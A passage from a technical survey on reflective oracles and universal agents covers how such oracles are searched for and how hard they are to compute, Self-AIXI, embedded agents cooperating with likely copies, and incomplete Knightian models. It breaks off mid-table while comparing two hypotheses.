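Garrabrant planned a series of posts but stopped because a coauthor was preparing a formal paper. When a reader later asked about the paper, Garrabrant referred them to posts by Diffractor, a pseudonymous researcher. Other posts continue the idea. *Distributed Cooperation* describes a procedure for finding a Pareto-optimal equilibrium, first for two players with two moves each and then for any finite number of players and moves. *Strategy nonconvexity induced by a choice of potential oracles* reports that the existence proof for cooperative oracles carries over from strategies to oracles. Building a full oracle from an arbitrary solution expressed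 in strategies is harder, and required an unrealistic continuity assumption.

### Adding noise to the answers

The *MIRIx Stanford report*, on a one-day workshop in May 2015, borrows another criterion from game theory, the trembling-hand equilibrium. It adds a small amount of noise to every oracle call and finds reflective oracles for the noisy programs. It then keeps only the limits of these oracles as the noise shrinks to zero.

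This doesn't help in the coordination game. If Column plays B almost always, B is still better for Row, and the other two equilibria also survive small amounts of noise.

Lowering the payoff for meeting at B from 1 to 0 would help. Both players could still choose B in equilibrium, since neither would gain by switching alone. Each comparison program would output 1 with probability exactly 1/2, so the oracle could always answer no. But if noise made Column play A even 1% of the time, A would be strictly better for Row. Row's comparison program would output 1 with probability 0.505, and the oracle would have to answer yes.

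### A lottery over oracles

Players might also use a fair coin to choose the oracle, so that both receive either the answers that lead to A or those that lead to B. They would then always make the same choice and earn 1.5 on average. The averaged oracle instead draws a separate random answer for each player, so their choices would differ half the time.

The Stanford workshop tried to define such lotteries, but its definition evaluates each action against the overall distribution of the other players' actions. In this example, Column plays A half the time overall, so Row would earn 1 from A and only 1/2 from B. Row should then never play B, so the lottery doesn't satisfy the definition.

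*A correlated analogue of reflective oracles* solves this by making each query concern the distribution of oracles given the answer to that query. When Row receives the answer B, it knows that Column has received B too, so B is its best choice. The resulting lotteries correspond exactly to the game's correlated equilibria, in which players may act on related random signals. Any average of two such lotteries is also valid, so the coin could lead to A with any probability.

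To avoid self-contradicting programs, the definition forbids a query from depending on its own answer. It also covers only a finite set of programs that provably halt. But these lotteries may be easier to compute. An algorithm can find approximate correlated equilibria in polynomial time, and the post conjectures that the same is true of approximate lotteries over oracles for a finite set of queries.

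## The search procedure that computes a reflective oracle in the limit

Algorithms that find equilibria can find an oracle's answers to a finite set of queries. A full reflective oracle covers every program, and Leike and colleagues note that, by a diagonal argument, no ordinary program can compute one.

Suppose a program could estimate, as accurately as we like, the probability that a particular reflective oracle answers yes to any query. We could then write another program, D, which works as follows.

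1. D obtains a copy of its own code.
2. D considers the query "does D output 1 with probability above 1/2?" and estimates, to within 1/4, the probability that the oracle answers yes.
3. D outputs 0 if the estimate is above 1/2, and 1 otherwise.

D tosses no coins and never consults the oracle, so it always produces the same output. A reflective oracle must therefore answer the query with certainty. If it always answers yes, the estimate is at least 3/4 and D outputs 0, so the answer should have been no. If it always answers no, the estimate is at most 1/4 and D outputs 1, so the answer should have been yes.

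The self-contradicting program acts on the oracle's random answer, so its own output is random and a probability of 1/2 is consistent. D acts on the probability of that answer, which is a fixed number, so randomising the answer does not help.

A program that imitated the oracle by tossing its own coins would fail in the same way. D could work through the possible coin tosses until at most 1/4 of the probability remained undecided, and so get the estimate it needs.

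### Partial oracles

Leike and colleagues found an algorithm whose guesses converge to a reflective oracle. According to Leike's thesis, Fallenstein sketched the proof and Leike developed it. Wyeth and colleagues later extended it to programs with more than two outputs.

The algorithm puts all queries in a fixed order and works in levels. At level *k* it chooses a partial oracle, which assigns each of the first *k* queries a probability, in multiples of 2^−*k*, that the answer is yes. Each level has finitely many partial oracles. Level 3 has 729, because each of the three queries has nine possible probabilities, and level 10 has about 10^30.

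The algorithm then checks whether a partial oracle is consistent with itself. It runs each program that the first *k* queries ask about, using the partial oracle in place of a real one, under these rules:

- The run ends without output if it takes more than *k* steps or makes a query that is not among the first *k*.
- If the partial oracle gives a query the value *v*, the program receives yes with probability *v* − 2^−*k* and no with probability 1 − *v* − 2^−*k*, or zero where these are negative. Otherwise the run ends without output.

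Since a run has at most *k* steps, the algorithm can go through every combination of coin tosses and answers and calculate the exact probability of each output. For a query about whether a program outputs 1 with probability above *p*, the value must be 1 if the run outputs 1 with probability above *p*, and 0 if the run outputs 0 with probability above 1 − *p*. Otherwise, any value passes.

The deduction of 2^−*k* allows for rounding. A real oracle's probabilities need not be multiples of 2^−*k*, and rounding them to the nearest multiple changes each by at most half that amount. After the deduction, the program receives each answer no more often than it would from the real oracle, so the output probabilities computed in a run are never too high. A rounded copy of a reflective oracle therefore always passes the check.

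### The self-contradicting program at level 3

Suppose the self-contradicting program's query about itself is among the first three, and the program finishes within three steps. If the query's value is *v*, the program outputs 0 with probability *v* − 1/8 and 1 with probability 7/8 − *v*. With a threshold of 1/2, the check gives the following results.

| Value of the query | Program outputs 0 | Program outputs 1 | Value required by the check |
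|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 7/8 | 1 |
| 1/8 | 0 | 3/4 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 1/8 | 5/8 | 1 |
| 3/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 | Any |
| 1/2 | 3/8 | 3/8 | Any |
| 5/8 | 1/2 | 1/4 | Any |
| 3/4 | 5/8 | 1/8 | 0 |
| 7/8 | 3/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 7/8 | 0 | 0 |

Only 3/8, 1/2 and 5/8 pass. At later levels the values that pass are 1/2 and its two neighbours on the grid, so at level 10 they all lie within 0.001 of 1/2.

Leike and colleagues deduct only half as much, which leaves 1/2 as the only surviving value. But with the smaller deduction, the probability of an output can fall from one level to the next, and their proof assumes that it can't. The version by Wyeth and colleagues, used here, corrects this. From level *k* to level *k* + 1, a value can fall by at most 2^−(*k*+1), and the deduction shrinks by that maximum, so the probability can't fall.

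### Extending and backtracking

A partial oracle at level *k* + 1 extends one at level *k* if it changes the value of each of the first *k* queries by at most 2^−(*k*+1). The search picks a partial oracle that passes the check at level 1, then an extension of it that passes at level 2, and so on. If no extension passes, the search goes back a level and tries another partial oracle there.

For example, suppose the search gives the self-contradicting program's query the value 3/8 at level 3. An extension may keep this value or change it to 5/16 or 7/16, but only 7/16 passes at level 4. The next values must be 15/32, 31/64 and so on, which approach 1/2.

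Slow programs can force the search to go back many levels. Suppose the fifth query asks whether a program outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, and the program outputs 1 after 1,000 steps. Through level 999 any value passes the check, so the search may have chosen 0 when the query first appeared at level 5. At level 1,000 the check requires the value 1. The changes allowed after level 5 add up to less than 1/32, so the value can be 1 at level 1,000 only if it was already 1 at level 5. If the search chose 0, it has to try all the other options at the levels in between before it returns to level 5 and changes the value.

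The search still revises each level only finitely often. A reflective oracle exists, and rounding it at every level gives an infinite chain of partial oracles, each of which passes the check and extends the one before. At least one option at level 1 therefore begins an infinite chain. Level 1 has finitely many options, and the search abandons an option only after all its extensions have failed, so it eventually reaches one it never abandons. The same argument then applies to level 2 and every later level.

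The search relies on the earlier existence proof, which uses Kakutani's theorem, to guarantee that it can always continue. So although Leike and colleagues describe the algorithm as a constructive proof that reflective oracles exist, it adds to the earlier proof without replacing it.

Wyeth and colleagues point out that the search never needs to explore the same partial oracle twice, even if several chains lead to it. In the example, 7/16 at level 4 extends both 3/8 and 1/2 at level 3.

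### Why the limit is reflective

Once the levels have settled, each query's value changes by smaller and smaller amounts and converges. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.6 when it uses the limiting oracle, and the query is whether this probability is above 0.5. At higher levels the runs last longer, answer more queries and lose less probability to the deductions, so the calculated probability rises towards 0.6. Once it passes 0.5, the check requires the value 1 at every later level, so the limiting oracle answers yes for certain. The same argument applies to queries where the oracle must answer no.

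Wyeth and colleagues add conditions that give each of a program's outputs a single cutoff and make those cutoffs sum to one. For each output, the partial oracle's values must not increase as the threshold rises, and at most one threshold may have a value strictly between 0 and 1. Across the program's outputs, the highest thresholds answered yes must add up to at most 1, and the lowest thresholds answered no must add up to at least 1. For example, if a program has three possible outputs, a partial oracle can't answer yes at the threshold 0.4 for all three.

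### What convergence does not provide

The search's guesses converge, so the oracle it finds is limit-computable. Leike and colleagues compare such a search to an "anytime algorithm", which gives a preliminary answer whenever it is stopped.

Once the search has revised level *k* for the last time, each value at that level is within 2^−*k* of its limit. But no program can tell in general when a level is final. If one could, we could wait for its signal and read off the oracle's probabilities to any accuracy, which D shows to be impossible. For the same reason, no program can calculate in advance how long the search will take to settle a level, or give an error bound for the search's current guess that shrinks to zero. At level 1,000, a program that will output 1 after a billion steps looks the same as one that will never output anything.

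An ordinary program can run the search and halt the next time it revises level *k*. A halting oracle could determine whether that program ever halts, and therefore whether level *k* is final. With a halting oracle, one could thus compute the limiting oracle to any accuracy.

Leike and colleagues prove that no single program can solve the halting problem with every reflective oracle. If such a program existed, it would work with a limit-computable reflective oracle. A machine D could then use that oracle to get halting answers, calculate the oracle's probability of answering yes about D, and do the opposite. The proof uses only the fact that the oracle is limit-computable, so the reflective oracles that do encode the halting problem can't be limit-computable.

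The result means that the equilibria of computable games and the Thompson sampling strategies are limit-computable if they use a suitable oracle. By contrast, Leike's thesis shows that AIXI is not limit-computable, although some strategies within ε of optimal are. Players with a reflective oracle avoid this problem partly because the oracle breaks exact ties.

A player who has to move in finite time can stop the search and use the current partial oracle, but the convergence theorems don't cover this case because they assume a complete reflective oracle from the first round.

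Two players could come to share an oracle by agreeing on the order of the queries and the order in which to try the options, because their searches then converge to the same oracle. In the coordination game, a search that tries high values first can settle on yes for both players' queries, so that both play A, while one that tries low values first can lead both to play B.

### The computability of the class

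With any reflective oracle, the class of environments contains every environment whose probabilities an ordinary program can estimate to any accuracy. Wyeth and colleagues add that if the oracle is limit-computable, every environment in the class has limit-computable probabilities. Both results also hold for strategies.

The class is strictly larger than the estimable one because it contains the dominant strategy ζ, which is not estimable. Suppose an ordinary program could estimate ζ's forecasts to within 0.01. Another program could then always play the move with the lower estimate, and ζ would lose at least 0.67 nats in every round. But this opponent is computable, so ζ's total loss against it can't exceed ln(1/*w*).

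If the oracle is limit-computable, its class of measures is also strictly smaller than the class of limit-computable measures. The earlier construction of a measure outside a given oracle's class needs only estimates of the completed programs' probabilities. A program with a halting oracle can compute these estimates, and anything such a program computes is limit-computable, so the constructed measure is limit-computable but outside the oracle's class.

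The upper bound depends on the choice of oracle. Any measure is computable with some reflective oracle, so a badly chosen oracle puts measures that are not limit-computable in the class.

### How hard it is to find some reflective oracle

Exactly how hard it is to compute a reflective oracle is still unclear, and no result from 2025 or 2026 appears to settle the question. Kusum cites the existing result that a reflective oracle can be limit-computable, and Wyeth and colleagues list the computability properties of reflective oracles as future work.

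Standard computability theory gives a partial answer. The chains of partial oracles form a tree in which every node has finitely many branches and a program can check every node. If such a tree is infinite, the low basis theorem of Carl Jockusch and Robert Soare, restated in *The reverse mathematics of the pigeonhole hierarchy* (2024), implies that it has an infinite path that is low, in the sense already described for oracles.

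That paper's theorem applies to the search tree, although the paper does not discuss reflective oracles. Level *k* of an infinite path gives the limiting oracle's probabilities to within 2^−*k*, so a low path yields a low reflective oracle. This supports the forum comment that low reflective oracles exist.

The same tree connects reflective oracles to the consistent guessing problem, the subject of the forum post where that comment appeared. The problem is to guess 0 or 1 for every program that outputs 0, outputs 1 or runs forever, and to guess correctly whenever the program halts.

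Any reflective oracle provides such guesses. For each program, we estimate to within 1/4 the probability that the oracle answers yes at the threshold 1/2, and guess 1 if the estimate is above 1/2 and 0 otherwise. If the program halts, that probability is 0 or 1, so the guess is correct.

Consistent guesses are also enough to find a reflective oracle. At each node of the tree, we split the branches into two groups, 0 and 1. We then write a program that searches ever deeper until every path in one group has ended, and outputs the number of the other group. If only one group contains an infinite path, the program eventually outputs that group's number, so a correct guess never leads us into a dead end. If both groups contain infinite paths, the program never halts, and we can follow either group. We keep splitting the chosen group until one branch is left, then move to the next level.

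Finding a reflective oracle is therefore exactly as hard as consistent guessing, a problem that no ordinary program can solve but that is strictly easier than the halting problem. Computing a particular one can be much harder.

### Finite lists and the cost of an equilibrium

An ordinary program can find reflective answers for a restricted list of queries. For a finite list, one way is to run any algorithm for finding Nash equilibria on the game that Fallenstein and colleagues construct from it. With 1,000 queries and at most ten calls per program, that game has 21,000 players.

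If each program must halt within a fixed number of steps, all the payoffs are fractions that an ordinary program can calculate. A program can then compute the oracle's answers to any accuracy and detect when it has reached that accuracy. The program D can't refute this bounded oracle, because D would have to compute the oracle's answers before producing an output. That takes longer than the time limit, so D is not on the list of programs that the oracle must be right about.

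Speed is a separate problem, because a reflective oracle's answers to the queries of machines playing a game form a Nash equilibrium of that game, and finding them is at least as hard as finding the equilibrium. In 2006, Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou, and then Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng, proved that finding a Nash equilibrium, even an approximate one, is PPAD-complete.

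PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, which can be found by following a path, but the path may be exponentially long. No known algorithm solves every problem in PPAD in polynomial time, and most researchers doubt that one exists. The hardness holds even for many-player games in which each player has two actions and a payoff that depends on only a few others. The machines that play these games have short programs, so time limits on the programs don't remove the difficulty.

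In the reduction from oracles to games, Fallenstein and colleagues write down a player's payoffs by listing every combination of answers that a program's oracle calls could return. A program that makes 30 calls has about a billion combinations, so the game can be exponentially larger than the programs it represents. The reduction therefore does not show that finding a bounded oracle is only as hard as finding an equilibrium.

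## Universal agents that predict their own actions

AIXI and the universal players described so far predict their opponents and the rules of the game, but choose their own future moves by planning. AIXI searches through every possible course of action. In *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues replaced most of this search with prediction. Their agent, Self-AIXI, predicts its own future actions from its past ones, just as it predicts the environment.

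Self-AIXI uses a mixture over environments to assign probabilities to the next observation and payoff, and a mixture over strategies to assign probabilities to its own next action. For each available action, it estimates the expected discounted payoff of taking that action and then behaving as the strategy mixture predicts. It takes the action with the highest estimate and updates the strategy mixture on that action.

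The agent estimates that each choice is at least as good as the behaviour it had predicted. As these small improvements build up in the history, the strategy mixture learns to predict them, so later forecasts of the agent's behaviour include them. Catt and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, Self-AIXI's expected payoff converges to AIXI's. They also ran practical approximations of both agents in five environments. The Self-AIXI approximation did better in three and equally well in two.

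### The strategy class that Self-AIXI needs

The proof assumes that Self-AIXI's own strategy belongs to the class its mixture covers. This is a single-player grain of truth problem. Adding Self-AIXI to a class that lacks it changes the mixture, which in turn changes Self-AIXI. Catt and colleagues left the choice of a suitable class to future work.

Wyeth and colleagues use a reflective oracle to define a class of strategies that contains a version of Self-AIXI. They take the strategies and environments that programs with the oracle can implement, along with a dominant mixture for each class. A program with the oracle can implement Self-AIXI because it can estimate both mixtures' forecasts, and from them the value of each action. If two actions have the same value, the oracle breaks the tie, as it does for best responses.

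### A detour that the agent does not expect to finish

Even an agent that predicts its own moves perfectly may do worse than AIXI. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 can stay and receive a reward of 0.5 each round, or leave. Leaving gives no reward in the first round. In the second, the agent can go on to a place that gives a reward of 1 in that round and every later one, or turn back, which gives no reward in that round and 0.5 in every later one. If we scale values so that a reward of 1 in every round has value 1, staying has value 0.5, leaving and going on 0.9, and leaving and turning back 0.405.

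Suppose the agent has always stayed and correctly predicts that it will keep staying. It also predicts that if it left, it would go on with probability only 0.1. It therefore values leaving at 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.405, or about 0.45, so it stays. The second prediction is wrong, because after leaving it would see that going on is better. But it never leaves, so it never finds this out.

Catt and colleagues exclude such cases with a condition they call "sensible off-policy". It limits the gap between the best value the agent could obtain and the value of behaving as it predicts. From some round on, the expected gap after any single action must be at most a fixed multiple of the expected gap after the agent's own action, and that multiple must be below 1/δ, where δ is the discount factor. The example violates this condition because the gap is 0.4 after staying and 0.495 after leaving, a ratio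 of 1.24, while 1/δ is 1/0.9, or about 1.11.

They conjectured that Self-AIXI meets this condition except in some exotic classes. Wyeth and colleagues note that nobody has shown that it does for any combination of strategy and environment classes, so supplying the strategy class does not complete the proof. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, mixtures with simplicity weights violate the condition.

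Planning a few moves ahead before relying on the forecast can help. In the example, an agent that planned two moves would choose its own second move, see that leaving is worth 0.9, and leave. The 2025 paper proves that agents whose planning horizon grows without limit, and whose errors shrink to zero, come to act almost optimally by their own beliefs. This result doesn't depend on the off-policy condition.

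The forecast also depends on what the agent infers from the move it is considering. Suppose it gives weight 0.96 to a strategy that stays and would turn back if it ever left, 0.02 to one that leaves and goes on, and 0.02 to one that leaves and turns back. Leaving would rule out the strategy that stays and make the other two equally likely, so the agent should value leaving at about 0.65. Without this update, it would value leaving at only 0.41, so it would stay.

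Wyeth and colleagues point out that one formula for Self-AIXI omits the update, probably unintentionally. They say the omission would make the agent a kind of causal decision theorist instead of an evidential one. Evidential decision theory judges an action by how good the news of having taken it would be.

### Universes that contain the agent

Self-AIXI's actions give it evidence about its own strategy but not about its environment, because it keeps separate mixtures over strategies and environments. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* merges them into a single mixture whose hypotheses are universes. Each universe generates the whole history, including the agent's own actions, and may contain other agents trying to predict this one.

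The agent updates its beliefs on its own actions as well as its observations. It then chooses the strategy with the highest expected payoff, using the mixture's probabilities for what follows given each action. The paper calls this an embedded best response. It requires a "grain of uncertainty", meaning that every history and action has positive probability, because otherwise the probabilities given an action might be undefined. Including a universe in which everything happens at random is enough to meet this requirement.

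A grain of truth now means that the mixture dominates the true universe, which includes the agent. If the agent had a different prior, it might act differently, which would change the true universe. When the property holds, Blackwell and Dubins's theorem implies that the agent's forecasts of its own actions and of everything else converge to the truth.

### Two ways to secure the grain of truth

If the hypotheses are ordinary programs, the class excludes universes that contain such agents, as it did for AIXI. The paper's first solution extends the reflective-oracle construction to universes. A program like Q, which divides by its own completed forecast, provides a dominant mixture that is itself in the class. Agents that use such a mixture can plan infinitely far ahead and have different priors.

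The paper objects to reflective oracles because programs that never answer still affect the forecasts, in an arbitrary way that depends on the oracle. Suppose half the prior weight is on a fair coin and half on a program that outputs 1 with probability 0.5, 0 with probability 0.2, and otherwise runs forever. Depending on the oracle, the mixture's probability for 1 can be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.65.

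The paper's alternative, the Reflective Universal Inductor (RUI), assigns probability 0.5 to a 1 and 0.35 to a 0. It leaves the remaining 0.15 unassigned, as Solomonoff induction does.

1. List the programs that write a history bit by bit and may consult an oracle. Before each bit, a program must fix a limit on its number of queries, without consulting the oracle.
2. Give each program a prior weight and define the RUI as the weighted sum of the programs' probabilities.
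3. Choose an oracle that answers questions about the RUI itself. A query consists of a history, a bit and a threshold *p*. The oracle reports whether the RUI gives the bit a probability above *p* after that history and, like a reflective oracle, may randomise only if the two are equal.

The third part is circular because the RUI includes programs that query the oracle. Suppose the RUI puts half its weight on a fair coin and half on a program that queries whether the RUI gives 1 a probability above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. As with the self-contradicting program, the oracle must answer yes half the time, which makes the RUI's probability of 1 exactly 1/2.

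The paper proves that a consistent oracle exists for every prior whose weights a program can approximate from below, including simplicity weights. The proof uses the limit on queries. It isn't clear whether a given prior has only one such RUI.

| | Reflective oracle | RUI oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Queries concern | The output of a single program | The forecast of the whole mixture |
| Programs that never answer | Affect the forecast as the oracle chooses | Add nothing to the forecast |
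| Queries per step | Unlimited | Limited in advance |
| Planning | Infinitely far ahead | A finite number of moves, then a forecast of the agent's own behaviour |
| Agents' priors | May differ | Must be the same |

No ordinary program can compute either oracle. The earlier argument that no such program can estimate the forecasts of the dominant strategy ζ also applies to the RUI.

An RUI oracle is also harder to compute than the easiest reflective oracles, at least if the prior weights sum to one. In that case, its probabilities for a first bit of 0 and a first bit of 1 add up to the total weight of the programs that write a first bit (a program that randomises contributes its weight times its probability of writing one). With unlimited queries, we can compute this total to any accuracy.

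To find out whether a particular ordinary program ever writes a bit, we run all the programs in parallel and add up the weights of those that have written one. We wait until this sum is less than the program's weight away from the total for all programs that ever write a bit. If the program hasn't written a bit by then, it never will. An RUI oracle of this kind therefore solves the halting problem, which a low reflective oracle cannot do. This doesn't rule out a limit-computable RUI, because the halting problem is limit-computable.

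### Cooperating with a likely copy

Because an embedded agent updates on its own actions, a choice can be evidence about other agents. Suppose a player in the one-round prisoner's dilemma, with the usual payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, believes that the other player's choice will match its own with probability *c*, whichever choice it makes. Its expected payoffs are

- 3*c* from cooperating, and
- *c* + 4(1 − *c*) = 4 − 3*c* from defecting.

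Cooperating is better news if 3*c* > 4 − 3*c*, which means *c* > 2/3. If *c* is 0.9, for example, cooperating has an expected payoff of 2.7 and defecting 1.3. If *c* is 0.5, the expected payoffs are 1.5 and 2.5.

A player might expect a match because the other player could be a copy of itself. Cooperating earns 3 against a copy, while defecting earns 1. Against an unrelated player, cooperating earns 1 less than defecting. Cooperating is therefore better news when the probability of a copy is above 1/3. If an unrelated player matches half the time, this threshold corresponds to a *c* of 2/3.

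The 2025 paper shows how the probability that players assign to being copies of each other can rise during a repeated game. In its example, two players have the same prior and care only about the current round. Each believes the other is either a copy of itself or an unrelated program that never randomises. They are in fact copies, so they always make the same move. The table starts from a 10% probability of a copy and assumes that half of the remaining programs defect in each round.

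| Rounds of mutual defection so far | Share of unrelated programs that would have defected throughout | Probability that the other is a copy | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10% | Defect |
| 1 | 1/2 | 18% | Defect |
| 2 | 1/4 | 31% | Defect |
| 3 | 1/8 | 47% | Cooperate |

Each later round of matching moves can only raise the probability of a copy, so the players cooperate forever. But if half of the unrelated programs always defect, that probability never exceeds 18%, and the players defect forever. The outcome therefore depends on the prior. In both cases the players' beliefs contain a grain of truth, because the class includes the strategy they end up using.

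### Why simple universes contain similar agents

A universe with two copies of an agent can be much shorter to describe than one with two different agents. Suppose the game takes 200 bits to describe and each agent takes 1,000. The game and two unrelated agents take about 2,200 bits. With two copies, a program can describe the agent once and reuse the description. If the instruction to reuse it takes 10 bits, the total is about 1,210. Under simplicity weights, the universe with copies has about 2^990 times the weight of the other.

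The paper proves more generally that under the Solomonoff prior, which uses these weights, an agent's strategy always carries information about its environment. The paper defines the degree of structural similarity within a universe as the logarithm of the ratio of the universe's prior weight to the product of the separate weights of its agent and its environment.

Suppose there are eight equally likely programs. With 10% probability both players run the same one, and otherwise their programs are drawn independently. A universe in which both run a particular program then has weight 0.1/8 + 0.9/64, or about 0.027, compared with 1/64, or about 0.016, if the programs were always independent. The ln(1/*w*) bound on prediction loss falls from 4.16 nats to 3.63. For two particular different programs, the bound rises to 4.26. These are upper bounds, so they don't prove that a player learns faster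 about copies. The paper does prove that, on average over universes weighted by the prior, beliefs that allow for similarity predict at least as well as beliefs that assume independence.

The paper takes simplicity as a reason to expect identical agents to cooperate. But this may not follow, because other simple opponents also get high prior weight. If adding "the other player always defects" to a universe takes 5 bits and adding "the other player runs my program" takes 10, the constant defector has 32 times the prior weight of the copy. Both hypotheses fit mutual defection equally well, so if both players have always defected, the probability of a copy never exceeds 1/33. The number of bits also depends on the programming language, so simplicity alone doesn't determine whether such agents cooperate.

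### Embedded equilibria

Mutual cooperation in the one-round prisoner's dilemma is not a Nash equilibrium, but players who each expect the other to match their choice have no reason to change. To describe such cases, the paper defines a subjective embedded equilibrium by two conditions:

- Each player's strategy is an embedded best response to its own beliefs.
- Each player's beliefs give the actual play the correct probabilities.

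In the ε-version, the strategies must still be exact best responses, but the beliefs may be wrong by up to ε about the probability of any event.

A player that is certain to cooperate still needs beliefs about what would happen if it defected. The paper obtains these beliefs as a limit. Suppose a player gives probability 1 − η to both players cooperating and a small probability η to both defecting. Given that it defects, it is certain that the other player does too, and this stays true as η shrinks to zero. It therefore expects a payoff of 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so mutual cooperation is a subjective embedded equilibrium.

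An embedded equilibrium replaces the players' private beliefs about such deviations with a shared "dependency distribution" that reflects how their strategies are actually related, for example because a designer requires all players to run the same code. Each player must best-respond to the others' actual play and uses the dependency distribution for any action it never takes.

Every Nash equilibrium is also an embedded equilibrium, with a dependency distribution that treats the players as independent. Every embedded equilibrium is also a subjective equilibrium, but the converse is false in both cases.

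These concepts can allow outcomes that Nash equilibrium rules out. In one-round matching pennies, suppose the dependency distribution makes the players always choose the same side. Then both playing heads with certainty is an embedded equilibrium. The player who wants a mismatch loses a point but expects to lose one by playing tails too. In the game's only Nash equilibrium, that player's expected payoff is 0.

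### Convergence without Nash equilibrium

The paper's main convergence theorem covers the same repeated games as Kalai and Lehrer's. It assumes that each player's mixture has a grain of truth and a grain of uncertainty, and that each player plays an embedded best response. For every ε > 0 there is a round after which, with probability above 1 − ε, the players' strategies and beliefs for the rest of the game form an ε-subjective embedded equilibrium. If all the players also have the same mixture, the play comes close to that of an ε-embedded equilibrium.

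The learning step is also the same, but Kalai and Lehrer's second step, from subjective equilibrium to Nash equilibrium, fails. That step changes the others' strategies so that they respond to a player's deviation as that player expects. But an embedded player may expect the others' moves to change in the same round in which it deviates, and a strategy can respond only to moves from earlier rounds. If each player treats its own strategy as independent of the others', the theorem again gives convergence to Nash equilibrium.

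In unknown games the guarantee is much weaker. The paper proves that any combination of deterministic strategies is a subjective embedded equilibrium under some set of beliefs, because the players' beliefs can be dogmatic. The same holds for ordinary Bayesian players. The paper leaves adapting Thompson sampling to embedded agents to future work.

Ordinary Bayesian players can also learn to cooperate in an unknown game if they give enough weight to the hypothesis that the environment copies their moves. They then believe that cooperating causes the other player to cooperate. An embedded agent also cooperates, but without this false belief, because it treats its choice only as evidence of what a similar agent will do.

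### The causal objection

A causal decision theorist would say that an action's being good news is not a reason to take it. The other player chooses at the same time, and whatever it chooses, defecting earns one more point than cooperating. In the repeated games the paper analyses, the framework's hypotheses also imply that one player's move has no effect on the other's in the same round. The reflective-oracle machines of the one-round games reason causally and defect even against identical copies of themselves.

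*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* accepts that the link is informational and not causal, but argues that an agent is part of its universe, so it cannot assume that everything else would stay the same if it acted differently. For example, an exact copy that doesn't randomise cannot cooperate in the same situation where the original defects. On this view, agents behave as if their actions decided which universe they live in.

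The paper gives two further reasons for using evidential reasoning. Evidential reasoning makes new forms of cooperation possible, and it suits current AI models, which learn to predict what follows from what and don't easily represent the effects of an intervention. Neither reason would persuade a causal decision theorist, because the first assumes that cooperation reached in this way is rational, and the second concerns how agents are built, not how they ought to choose.

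The reply is strongest for exact copies who know they are copies, and weaker when a player only suspects a similarity. Suppose a player starts with a 50% probability that its opponent is a copy, but the opponent is an unrelated program that always cooperates. The player cooperates from the first round, and the opponent's moves fit the copy hypothesis. The player therefore keeps cooperating and gets 3 a round, although it could get 4 by defecting. It may go on believing that the opponent would probably defect if it did, because it never defects and so never sees evidence against this.

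## Agents whose models describe only part of the world

The agents in the previous section have a true hypothesis about their universe only with the help of an oracle that no ordinary program can compute. A real agent has limited computing power and lives in a world much larger than itself. Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) contrasts this agent with a person playing a video game, who can in principle hold in mind the whole game and every other game it might be. An agent inside the world cannot do this, because an exact model of the world would have to include an exact model of the agent, which alone would be as big as the agent.

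Most guarantees for Bayesian learners assume realizability, which means that the true environment has positive prior probability. In games, this assumption is called a grain of truth.

### When every hypothesis is false

Without realizability, the ln(1/*w*) bound still limits how much worse the player can predict than any one of its hypotheses. But if all the hypotheses predict badly, the player may too. Suppose an opponent tosses a fair coin every round, and the player's only hypotheses are that heads has probability 1/3 or 2/3, with equal weight. Each head doubles the odds of 2/3 and each tail halves them. The number of heads minus the number of tails wanders without limit in both directions, so the player becomes almost certain of one hypothesis, then of the other, and switches forever.

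*Embedded Agency* lists further failures, including arbitrarily bad estimates of averages and mistaken causal structure. It adds that AIXI's predictions keep up with those of any computable predictor, but the known optimality results for its actions all assume realizability.

In most learning problems, the realizability assumption is unrealistic but consistent, whereas in a game it can be self-contradictory. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of mapping the final route of an unfinished road when the builders will see the map and deliberately choose a different route. Each player in matching pennies is like both the mapmaker and the builders, because they try to predict the other player while avoiding being predicted.

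Limits on computing power produce the same conflict. Suppose an agent's hypotheses are 50 programs that each take up to 1,000 steps per move, and the agent runs them all before acting. It needs about 50,000 steps, so its own program is too slow to be one of its hypotheses. If it raises the limit to 50,000 steps, it needs about 2.5 million. *Attacking the grain of truth problem*, a post on the Alignment Forum, concludes that two agents of equal power seem unable to comprehend each other.

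### Incomplete models

Reflective oracles solve the grain of truth problem by making the agent more powerful. The post instead proposes weakening the agent's hypotheses so that each describes only part of the world, as Newton's laws predict how an object falls but not who wins an election. An agent that cannot simulate its opponent may still notice regularities in the opponent's behaviour.

An incomplete model expresses a regularity as a set of probability distributions, and it is true if the actual distribution belongs to the set. The set is convex, so it contains every average of its members. For example, a model of two bits might specify only that they differ. It then allows 01 and 10 with any probabilities that sum to one. Uncertainty without probabilities is called Knightian. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* notes that models of this kind have a long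 history.

One way to act on such a model is to choose the strategy with the highest worst-case expected payoff, a rule known as maximin. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, applies it to bets in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024). A player who knows only that the probability of red is between 0.3 and 0.6 will pay at most 30 for a bet that returns 100 on red, and at most 40 for one that returns 100 otherwise. A Bayesian's two prices would add up to 100, because a Bayesian assigns red a single probability.

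Suppose a player guesses the bits of an endless sequence and earns 1 for each correct guess. Every even-numbered bit is 0, and the odd-numbered bits come from a process too complex to model. The player's incomplete model contains every distribution in which the even bits are all 0. In even rounds, the player guesses 0 and wins. In odd rounds, a player who doesn't randomize could lose every time, but a coin toss wins half the time on average, provided the bits don't depend on the toss. The player can therefore guarantee an average of 3/4 a round.

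A Bayesian whose hypotheses all predict every bit has to forecast the odd bits too, and this can make its forecasts of the even bits worse. Suppose 90% of the odd bits are 1, and the Bayesian starts with equal weight on two hypotheses.

| | Even bit is 0 | Odd bit is 1 | Average log-loss per pair of bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | Always | Probability 0.5 | 0.693 |
| Hypothesis B | Probability 0.8 | Probability 0.9 | 0.548 |

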